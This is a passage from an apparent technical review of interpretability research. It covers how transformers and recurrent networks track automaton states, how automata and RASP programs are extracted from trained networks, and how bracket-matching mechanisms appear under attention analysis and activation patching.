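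The most direct evidence about the memory comes from changing the text. The model's next answer was almost always right when Zhang and colleagues falsified earlier states but left the last one intact, but accuracy fell to 0.017 when they falsified the last state. A machine that reads its state from the last token should fail this way, because it would apply the right transition to the wrong state. It would have been useful to measure how often the model's answer was the state that follows from the false one, which would have made this an interchange intervention on the text.

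### Errors, skipped steps and longer inputs

Training can make a model keep some of the state in its activations instead of relying only on the scratchpad. After Zhang and colleagues trained a model on scratchpads with a false last state, its accuracy on such errors rose to 0.896. Probes could read the true previous state from its activations even though the text gave a false one. The model seemed to retrieve the true state from one position earlier, where it had computed that state before the false token appeared. Blocking attention to that position in the last layer reduced a probe's accuracy for the next state from above 0.9 to nearly zero. Doing the same to a model trained without errors had little effect.

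The researchers also trained models on scratchpads with some states missing. Probes at the last position could then read the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in later layers. Suppressing the next state made the one after it almost unreadable, which suggests that the model computed the transitions one after another in successive layers, though only three of them. Li and colleagues had found no sign of this sequential algorithm in models that tracked permutations without a scratchpad.

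Longer inputs were a much bigger problem. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols, with explicit position encodings removed to help them generalize.

| Input length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad transformer | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The transition function is the same at every length, so the failure on longer inputs probably comes from the step that fetches the next symbol. In Zhang's format, all *n* symbols come before the states, and the symbol the model needs is always *n* positions before the last written state. For an input of 25 symbols, the model must therefore look back 25 positions, which it never did in training. In Liu's alternating format, the symbol and the previous state are always next to each other. Zhang and colleagues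 did not test this explanation. They found that the model activated the wrong neurons more often once it had passed the longest training length, but they doubt that this is the main cause.

### Removing the written steps

A network can also learn with a scratchpad and then learn to do without it. Yuntian Deng and colleagues introduced a method in 2024 that starts training with all the steps written out and gradually removes them. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues applied it to modular counters and rearrangements of three objects, with inputs of 15, 20 or 25 symbols. Transformers trained from the start to give only the final state failed. With gradual removal, earliest states first, many runs ended with more than 95 percent accuracy, including about a third of those on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7. A schedule that left increasingly wide gaps between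 the written states also worked, but removing the latest intermediate states first failed every time on these counters.

The trained model might unroll the written steps across its layers, one transition per layer, or switch to a shallow parallel solution. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this by varying the shape of the network. Unrolling 25 steps would take about 25 layers, but four-layer models succeeded, and on some counters even one-layer models did. For the counter modulo 7, they also compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers with roughly equal parameter counts. The wide, shallow networks succeeded more often, and the 25-layer networks did poorly.

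So the network does not need one layer per step. These experiments measured only success rates, so they did not identify the parallel solution or what the deep networks did when they succeeded. A scan that combines 25 symbols in pairs needs five layers, so the four-layer networks more likely handled the counters by counting. At 20 million parameters, the deep networks' MLPs were 512 units wide, compared with 4,096 in the four-layer networks, so the deep networks may have been harder to train.

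The models' errors also suggest that they count. As the models wrote out fewer states, their accuracy fell on inputs with unusually large totals, such as parity strings in which 80 percent of the symbols were 1s. Models that wrote out every state made few errors on these inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues propose that without the written states, the MLP has to reduce a sum of many numbers instead of adding just two, and that it learns this poorly for rare totals.

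Counters modulo a prime were especially difficult, with those modulo 11 and 13 harder to internalize than those modulo 14, 15 and 16. The researchers prove that a network can track a counter modulo 15 as separate counters modulo 3 and 5, which takes a narrower MLP, and they conjecture that this makes the counter easier to learn. The conjecture doesn't explain the result for 16, which can't be split this way because it is a power of a single prime.

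For parity, they could prove how a simplified one-layer transformer learns to work without the written steps. The model has to learn the parity of *k* out of *d* bits without being told which *k* matter. At first, the position that writes the first running parity attends only to the first relevant bit. Each time a written step is removed, training adds the next relevant bit to that position's attention. Eventually the position sums all *k* bits, and the MLP outputs whether the total is odd. The researchers fixed this MLP in advance to handle any total, so the model avoids the errors seen in the experiments.

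Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a deeper network can absorb the steps layer by layer. They arranged parity as a tree, so that eight relevant bits give four results for pairs, then two for groups of four, then the answer. Their training replaces the written results with blank tokens, one level at a time. Each blank position learns to attend to the two results it must combine, and the tree ends up spread over three layers. The design strongly favours this outcome, because the attention mask follows the levels of the tree and each stage trains one layer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports a less engineered example. A model learned multiplication while its written steps were gradually removed, and it formed an "attention tree" whose first layer picked out the pairs of digits needed for each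 digit of the answer.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to answer directly without gradual removal, using a mixture of examples with different numbers of written states. Each example had a token specifying the length of the answer. The same model learned both to answer immediately and to write out every state, and it handled unusual totals better when it wrote out the states.

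## Extracting an automaton or a program automatically

Li and colleagues could test for a scan because they had already thought of it. If a network runs an algorithm that nobody has thought of, testing candidates can only rule them out. Some researchers have therefore tried to generate explanations automatically, either by learning an automaton from the network's outputs or by rewriting its weights as a short program.

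### Querying a network with L*

A language here is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. An automaton accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in one of certain chosen states. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that finds the smallest automaton that accepts exactly the strings in an unknown language. It does this by asking a "teacher" two types of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the algorithm.

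L* relies on the fact that if two strings lead to the same state, adding the same suffix to both must give the same answer. It keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. For strings with an even number of 1s, a single column is enough, with nothing added to the prefix:

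| Prefix | In the language? |
|---|---|
| (empty) | yes |
| 0 | yes |
| 1 | no |
| 10 | no |
| 11 | yes |

L* starts with the empty prefix and extends it by each symbol. The row for 0 matches the row for the empty prefix, so reading a 0 leads back to the starting state. The row for 1 is new, so L* adds a second state and extends 1 in the same way. The rows for 10 and 11 both match existing ones. Every transition now has a destination, so L* proposes a two-state parity counter, and the teacher confirms it.

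Counterexamples matter when the table is too coarse. Suppose the language instead contains strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three. The table changes only in that 11 is now a "no", so L* proposes a two-state automaton that rejects every string containing a 1. The teacher might return 111 as a counterexample. L* adds this string and its prefixes to the table, where 1 and 11 have identical rows. But appending a 1 to each gives 11, which is not in the language, and 111, which is. L* therefore adds the suffix 1 as a second column, which separates the two prefixes and gives the correct three states.

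In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used recurrent networks as the teacher and answered membership queries by running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on infinitely many strings, and random testing is slow to find a difference once the two almost agree.

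They solved this by building a second, rougher automaton, dividing the network's state space into regions and treating each region as a state. They explored both automata in parallel. If one region corresponded to two different states in L*'s proposed automaton, some suffix had to separate those states, so they added that suffix to the strings that had led to the region and ran the network on the results. Either L*'s automaton was wrong and they had a counterexample, or the region was too large and they split it. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which L*'s automaton and the network disagree. However, the two automata can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network.

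The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds from each of seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a set of small benchmark languages. In 36 of 54 runs with randomly generated languages, the final automaton matched the network's training language exactly. An older method, which divided each dimension of the state space into equal intervals, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states.

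Extraction with L* also exposed errors in networks that looked perfect. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, extraction found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But L* could not find a small automaton for this network. The last automaton it produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended extraction to very large or even infinite alphabets.

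### Machines extracted from transformers

A transformer has no single state vector that it updates after each symbol. In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) instead used the residual stream after the final layer, just before the network turns it into an output. Their transformers had one layer, four attention heads and a residual stream 16 numbers wide, and were trained on strings of 32 symbols. The extraction produced Moore machines, which are automata that give an output in every state, so the L* table holds outputs instead of "yes" and "no".

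In one experiment, the networks trained only on valid strings and learned to predict which symbols could come next. One language consisted of 01 repeated any number of times. Its automaton has three states: one where the next symbol must be 0, one where it must be 1, and a "garbage" state that it enters at the first illegal symbol and never leaves. The extracted machine had only two states and stayed in its current state when it read an illegal symbol. It is equivalent to Liu and colleagues' walker in a corridor of two squares, where a wall blocks any illegal move.

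On random strings of about 100 symbols, the network scored 0.045 against the intended machine and 1.000 (a perfect match) against the extracted one. Its training data contained no illegal symbols, so it had no examples from which to learn the garbage state. Extraction is most useful when, as here, it reveals that a network has learned something other than what the researchers intended.

They then trained networks on random strings labelled with the correct state at every position. The extraction recovered exactly the intended machine from every network in the table below except one parity network, where it ran out of time. Each score is an average over three networks.

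| Language or automaton | States | Agreement at length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Starts with a 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| Corridor of two squares | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Corridor of three squares | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| 01 repeated | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Even length | 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
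| Length divisible by three | 3 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.551 |

Extraction can therefore produce a perfectly correct automaton from a network that doesn't follow it. It tests short strings first, where the "even length" network does behave like a two-state automaton, and it can stop before reaching the lengths at which the network fails. A perfect score can also mislead, because random strings almost always break the "01 repeated" pattern within a few symbols. A network that always answered "garbage" would score 0.997 at length 1,000. On valid strings, the real network began to mistake the ordinary states for the garbage state after about ten symbols.

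Adriaensen and Maene also looked for the states inside the networks. Normalization gives all the final vectors the same length, so only their direction matters. In the two-square corridor, strings that ended in the same state produced vectors pointing in almost the same direction (average cosine similarity above 0.999). They found no such alignment in the parity network. As with the last-layer neurons in GPT-2, the alignment is only modest evidence about the mechanism, because any network that outputs the correct state must separate the states by this point.

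They hypothesize that a one-layer transformer can learn an automaton if a finite number of symbols determines the state. In the two-square corridor, the last symbol is enough. In the three-square corridor, two identical moves in a row always end at a wall. For "only 1s", a single 0 anywhere determines the state, and for "starts with a 1", the first symbol does. The attention patterns fit this hypothesis. For example, one head in the "starts with a 1" network attended almost exclusively to the first position. The paper reports no ablations or patching to confirm that the networks depend on these patterns.

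The hypothesis did predict where the networks would fail. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one symbol of an n-symbol input changes a transformer's output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, so a single decisive symbol should lose its influence as the string grows. When Adriaensen and Maene gave the "only 1s" network a 0 followed by a long row of 1s, it output the wrong state from position 54 onwards. Random test strings almost never contain such long runs of 1s, which explains the perfect scores in the table. The three-square network failed within 40 symbols on 010101..., in which no move is immediately repeated. One layer was therefore enough for these small corridors on typical strings, but not on all strings.

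Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, treated BERT, a transformer that reads the whole string at once and classifies it, as a black box. They trained a recurrent network to imitate BERT's answers and its final summary vector, then ran L* on that network to extract an automaton. For most of the languages BERT had learned, the automaton gave the same answer as BERT on every test string.

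The results are harder to interpret for languages that BERT had not learned. Three states are enough to recognize binary numbers divisible by three, but the extracted automaton had about 30 and agreed with BERT on only 69 percent of strings. Zhang and colleagues take such large automata as a sign that BERT memorizes sequences. The extra states could equally result from errors in the recurrent network, which matched BERT on only 65 percent of the strings. For parity, the recurrent network matched BERT on 50 percent of strings, while the automaton extracted from that network matched BERT on 99.6 percent, and it is unclear how the automaton could be so much more accurate than the network. Zhang and colleagues call the state transitions a "simulation", since BERT doesn't process the string one symbol at a time.

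L* has a more basic limitation as a tool for studying mechanisms. It learns from a network's answers, so it extracts the same automaton from any two networks that give the same answers, even if their mechanisms differ. Dividing up the activations, as Weiss and colleagues did, helps find counterexamples, but the automaton still describes only the network's answers. Working from the network's weights would avoid this, but it takes a lot of computation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a transformer like those behind current language models can be translated into an automaton with numerical weights, but does not test the translation on real models because of the computation required.

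### Tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem

Researchers can also use the idea behind the L* table to check a network against a known automaton. The Myhill–Nerode theorem says that for any two states of a minimal automaton, some suffix is valid after one but not the other, though that suffix may have to be long. For example, suppose a box can hold at most four balls and the only move is to add one. Adding one or two more balls is legal whether the box contains one ball or two, but adding three more is legal only if it contains one. A test that checks only the next move would miss this difference.

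*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the game Connect Four in which players keep dropping disks until all seven columns are full. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its next move is valid in more than 99 percent of states.

Their tests compare what a model allows after two different sequences. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two that lead to different states. For these, the researchers find the shortest continuations that are valid after the first sequence but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model correctly allows after the first sequence and rules out after the second. Precision is the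 share of the differences the model does make that are real. (The neuron measures of the same names, which Zhang, Du and colleagues used on GPT-2, compare activations. These compare only outputs.)

They trained GPT-2-style transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths computed after random changes to the street lengths, or random walks. The best model for the shortest paths had 89.3 million parameters, and the best model for each of the other two route types had 1.5 billion.

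| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models passed the usual checks, and the first found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips. But even the random-walk model treated two routes to the same place consistently only half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from that model's directions, the map contained physically impossible streets. A second map, which they made from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one. Random errors alone therefore do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

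The failures had practical effects. Replacing 1 percent of the shortest-path model's turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent cut it to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes almost every time with 10 percent replaced. It had a poor compression score but an almost perfect distinction score, so distinction may matter more than compression for coping with detours. The shortest-path models' low scores may also partly reflect their training data, which never contained legal but wasteful turns, but this doesn't explain the random-walk model's poor compression score.

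Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in eight language models, which they tested on puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21, and the other models' precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. On the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

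The researchers who applied L* to recurrent networks also designed RASP, a programming language introduced in 2021 whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" decides which positions attend to which, "aggregate" averages values over the selected positions, and elementwise operations apply a function at each position, as an MLP does. In RASP, the counting network for parity becomes one aggregation followed by one elementwise operation. Unlike a Boolean circuit, a RASP program works for strings of any length.

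Translating a program into a network is fairly easy. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the compiled network's algorithm is known for certain, it is useful for testing interpretability methods. Recovering a program from a network that learned its weights in training is much harder.

### Decompiling a trained transformer

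*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for automatically extracting programs from small GPT-2-style models. The method first rewrites the whole network in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, without simplifying anything.

The difficulty with a residual stream is that its individual dimensions usually mean nothing. But it is a sum of terms with known origins, so the rewriting keeps each term as a separate variable. At the input, the vector at position i is

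$$y_i = E\,t_i + P\,p_i,$$

where $t_i$ and $p_i$ contain a single 1 that marks the symbol and the position, and E and P are the network's embedding matrices. An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K scores position j by $(Qy_i)^\top(Ky_j)$. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is

$$t_i^\top\,(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j.$$

The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every symbol, so a person can read off how strongly a 3 attends to a 7, for example. The other three terms involve positions. The head's output also splits into two weighted tallies, one of symbols and one of positions, and both become variables for the next layer. MLPs become elementwise operations whose inputs have known meanings, though the functions they compute may still be hard to interpret.

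The rewriting is exact if the network's normalization steps are linear. In real networks they aren't, because they divide each vector by a number that depends on the vector, so the researchers replace this number with a constant and check that the outputs hardly change. The program can also get very long, because it needs a line for every path through the network and so grows exponentially with depth. It has 56 lines for a model with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 for one with four layers and four heads.

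The next step, causal pruning, removes connections that have little effect on the network's outputs. It attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to keep the outputs nearly unchanged while closing as many gates as possible. It starts with large groups of lines, so it doesn't have to write out all 16 million. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "equal to" or "pick the largest". If this fails, it looks for a sparse matrix of whole numbers, or leaves the researcher to study a function through examples of its inputs and outputs.

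Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if the program matches the network's predictions at every position that matters on at least 90 percent of inputs. These inputs have up to 150 symbols, while the networks were trained on inputs of at most 50 symbols.

One of their networks learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number appears twice. Slightly simplified, the recovered program is:

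```
1. s1       = select(key: position, query: position, key == query - 1)
2. previous = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2       = select(key: previous, query: token, key == query)
4. next     = aggregate(s2, token)
5. scores   = next + bias towards the end marker
6. output   = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14, 23. Lines 1 and 2 store at each position the token just before it, so the position of the 6 stores a 23. The last token written is 23, so lines 3 and 4 find the position that stores a 23 and fetch the token there, which is 6. If 23 appeared twice in the list, two positions would match and the program could not distinguish between them. A special rule for the separator after the list starts the copy, and the bias in line 5 ends it.

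Lines 3 and 4 work like induction heads, attention heads that interpretability researchers had already found in language models. Here the method found the mechanism without anyone looking for it.

The recovered program for finding the most frequent symbol in a string is even shorter, at three lines. It tallies the symbols with equal weights and uses the tally directly as the scores. Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line program reduced to these three lines.

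### Successes, failures and longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* helped establish the conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. If this is true, the networks that generalize should be the ones that can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues found this pattern on the algorithmic tasks. On eight tasks, including sorting, counting upwards and copying lists without repeats, at least one network generalized, and the method decompiled it. On parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats, no network generalized and the method decompiled none. Even within a single task, the method decompiled the networks that generalized and no others.

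The match was looser for 17 languages that finite automata can recognize. Networks generalized on 14 of them, but the method worked on only nine of those 14. In the other five, it could not make the normalization linear. One of these five networks had learned to recognize brackets nested at most three deep, although decompilation succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. It seems unlikely that only depth three lacks a short program, so this failure probably reflects the method more than the network.

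The link between generalizing and being decompilable also weakened when the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starts. For copying lists in which pairs of neighbours never repeat, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, two could be decompiled and none generalized. The programs were fairly stable. Ten networks that found the most frequent symbol had seven different wirings after pruning, but all gave the same program.

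The failures also call for caution because the program has to match the network at lengths up to 150. A network that doesn't generalize gives erratic answers on long inputs, which a short program is unlikely to reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and failed beyond it. Three of the six decompiled when the program had to match only up to length 50. So some of these networks may run a simple program on short inputs, but others seem to be complicated even at lengths where they are right.

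A decompiled program is stronger evidence about mechanism than an automaton from L*, because each line corresponds to particular weights and the pruning intervenes on the network itself. The pruning shows that the remaining parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but other programs might fit equally well, and the threshold lets the program differ from the network on up to a tenth of inputs. Huang and colleagues don't expect whole language models to reduce to short programs, though they think parts of them might.

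### Comparing two networks without explaining either

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They first create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then measure similarity by how well a linear transformation maps one network's activations onto another's. If both networks use the same algorithm, each should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network. Their congruity score is 1 if the two kinds of comparison are indistinguishable and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

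To test the measure, they wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure also reflected degrees of similarity.

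They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different subnetworks for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If the measure is right, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to a Pythia model 17 times larger.

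The method still needs some interpretability work in advance to establish which components don't matter. For the name task, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

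## Bracket matching, where attention patterns mislead

Attention maps are the easiest part of a transformer to inspect, and they provided most of the evidence about what happens inside the corridor models. For bracket matching, researchers had a clear idea of what the maps should look like, but the maps of many trained networks didn't fit it.

The task is to continue a string of brackets so that each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. After `({}`, for example, the next symbol may be `)` or any opening bracket, but not `}`. Programmers solve this with a stack, a list in which each opening bracket goes on top and each closing bracket removes the top item.

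Unlimited nesting allows infinitely many possible stacks, so no finite automaton can track them all. Researchers therefore often limit the depth. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that this limit matches the shallow nesting of natural language and makes the task possible for attention networks of fixed size. Papers call the resulting language a bounded Dyck language and write it Dyck-(k, m), where k is the number of bracket types and m is the maximum depth.

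A bounded Dyck language has a finite automaton whose states are the possible stacks. Dyck-(2, 4), which has two bracket types and a maximum stack height of four, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 states, plus a garbage state if the automaton must also reject illegal strings. Dyck-(20, 10) has about 10.8 trillion states, yet networks with fewer than 140,000 parameters have learned it, so they can't be storing a transition table.

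A transformer doesn't need the whole stack at any one moment. For example, the prefixes `({` and `{{` allow the same next symbols, and their options differ only after a `}`. Because a transformer can reread its input at every position, it could find the top bracket each time without storing the rest.

### The expected solution

In 2021 Yao, Peng and colleagues wrote a two-layer solution by hand. The first layer computes the depth at every position, and the second attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is always the last unmatched one.

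| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `{` | `}` | `{` | `}` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stack | `(` | `({` | `(` | `({` | `(` |

At position 5 the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the first symbol, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang reported in 2020 that trained transformers put almost all their last-layer attention on this bracket.

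### The balance condition

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked which attention patterns can solve the task. They analysed two-layer transformers with a "minimal" first layer, which passes only the type and depth of each bracket to the second layer.

Such a network can distinguish `({}{}` from `{{}{}` only by attending to the first bracket, because both strings end with the same symbol at the same depth. Inserting more copies of `{}` after that bracket does not change the correct continuations, but it makes the first bracket an ever smaller part of what attention collects. If each pair leaves a remainder a tenth the size of the first bracket's contribution, the remainders from ten pairs equal that contribution, and those from 100 pairs are ten times as large. The two strings then produce nearly the same vector, so an MLP with fixed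 weights gives nearly the same output for both. A network that is right at every length therefore needs matching brackets to cancel exactly. The argument resembles the pumping lemma of automata theory, which repeats part of a string to show that no finite automaton can recognize a particular language.

To write this as a formula, let s(q, x) be the score that attention at bracket q gives to bracket x, and let $v_x$ be the vector it copies from x. Let o be an opening bracket and c the closing bracket that matches it. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the pair cancels if

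$$e^{s(q,o)}\,v_o + e^{s(q,c)}\,v_c = 0.$$

The vectors $v_o$ and $v_c$ don't depend on q. The equation can therefore hold for every q only if the ratio of the two weights is always the same, which means that

$$s(q,o) - s(q,c) = s(q',o) - s(q',c)$$

for any two closing brackets q and q′ that leave something open. This is the balance condition. The attention a bracket receives and the attention its partner receives must stand in the same ratio, whichever closing bracket they are seen from. Opening brackets don't count as q, because after an opening bracket the top of the stack is the current symbol and the network has nothing to look up.

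Wen et al. also prove a converse, that if the scores are balanced, some choice of the copied vectors, together with a large enough MLP, gives optimal predictions for strings of any length.

The condition permits a wide range of attention patterns. Uniform attention gives every bracket the same score, so both sides of the equation are zero. A corollary is that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can solve the task. The first layer can compute the depth the same way the counting network for parity computes its total, with +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. In the second layer, each opening bracket adds 1 to a slot for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1 from the same slot. After `({}{}`, only the slot for a round bracket at depth 1 is nonzero, so the MLP outputs `)`. The vector at the last position contains the entire stack, but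 the uniform attention map reveals nothing about it.

### Why one weight matrix is not enough

Wen and colleagues also prove that, for any given transformer, a sufficiently large transformer with random weights will almost certainly approximate it closely once the right weights are set to zero. The proof uses the "lottery ticket" idea that a large random network already contains useful smaller ones.

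Pruning the same random network can therefore produce two transformers that run different algorithms. Any weight kept in both has the same random value, and the algorithms differ because of which weights were kept across the whole network. Inspecting a single matrix is not a reliable way to identify the algorithm.

The theorem is about which networks can exist. Training differs from pruning random weights, and it may favour networks that are easier to interpret. The uniform-attention network was also constructed rather than trained, so it took experiments to find out what training produces.

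### What the trained models looked like

Wen and his co-authors trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(2, 4). The models reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but their attention maps varied greatly and typically did not match the expected pattern. On one measure, the average difference between two models' maps was 2.20 for one set of models and 2.27 for another, about four-fifths of the 2.85 for random maps.

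Trained models also don't have to be balanced, because they only need to work at the lengths they are trained on. Huang and colleagues note that the lack of balance may hurt only on much longer inputs. Wen and colleagues found that models closer to balance generalized better to longer strings. They then penalized models during training for changing their prediction when the input contained extra matched brackets, which shouldn't affect it. This improved both balance and length generalization.

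The evidence that balance itself causes the improvement is weaker. On unfinished bracket strings, the correlation between balance and generalization disappeared, although the penalty still helped. The penalty directly rewards the model for ignoring irrelevant brackets, which is most of what it must do to handle longer strings, so the penalty could help whether or not the attention scores become balanced.

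### Finding the top of the stack by intervention

Wen and colleagues call a method "myopic" if it examines single components, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix. Activation patching instead measures a component's effect on the whole network's output. In the uniform-attention network, replacing the vector copied from the first bracket of `({}{}` with the one from `{{}{}` changes the answer from `)` to `}`, even though the attention map shows no pattern. The theorems don't rule out methods like patching, and Wen and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" mechanistic interpretability. They also warn that an attention map that looks easy to read can mislead.

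Later intervention experiments found transformers that look up the top bracket on the stack. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10) and on harder languages with up to 40 bracket types. At closing brackets, the second layer put roughly 98 percent or more of its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket. In the harder languages, blocking this connection lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

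In the patching experiment, the researchers changed the type of an opening bracket and restored clean activations at the position that predicts its partner. Restoring them had no effect before the second attention step and gave full recovery after it. The researchers note that the full recovery is guaranteed, because everything after that step depends only on the restored vector. The lack of recovery before the step shows that the first layer had not yet retrieved the bracket's type. In one additional run, however, the first layer did retrieve it.

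Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the networks encode depth without using it for prediction, because removing the direction a probe had found left accuracy unchanged. But they had probed the output of the final layer, which comes after all the attention steps. When they instead removed probe directions from the queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. This suggests that the lookup does rely on some of this information, though they report no comparison with random directions.

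These networks seem to use the input as their memory and look up the top of the stack when they need it. The experiments did not recover a stored stack, but they also did not test whether the networks store anything below the top item. Probing for the second-highest open bracket, then intervening on what the probe finds, could help distinguish this lookup from the uniform-attention solution, which stores every open bracket.

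It isn't clear why these maps fit the expected pattern so much better than Wen's. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have tested, is the number of bracket types. The uniform-attention solution needs one slot per type and depth, so it needs eight slots for Dyck-(2, 4) and 200 for Dyck-(20, 10). The widest of Sharma's networks had a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Unless a network compresses the slots, a lookup needs fewer dimensions.

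### When the simplified explanation fails

Simplifying even a correct outline of the algorithm can lead to wrong predictions about the network's behaviour. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained similar two-layer networks on Dyck-(20, 10) and found solutions that resembled Yao's. They then ran the network with the second layer's queries and keys reduced to their four most important dimensions.

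The simplified network gave almost exactly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket structures, but often gave different answers on new structures of the same depth, where the original remained nearly perfect. The main dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the network needed on unfamiliar strings.

Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original network except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. A researcher who trusted it would have overestimated how well the original network generalizes.

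### Counters instead of stacks

With only one bracket type, a counter can replace the stack, because only the stack's height matters. For one bracket type nested at most two deep, Huang and colleagues' decompiler reduced a one-layer network to a program that computes a weighted tally of the symbols and then applies a function at each position. The program matched the network perfectly.

Some papers use the word "stack" for such counters. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn trained one-layer transformers on strings in which several bracket types interleave freely, so that `({)}` is legal. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) reports that probes could read the depth of each type, but this task needs only one counter per type. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed the main direction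 that such a probe used. The share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But Singh intervened on the final vectors. In any network that answers correctly, these must encode which depths are above zero, so the result doesn't reveal how the network counts.

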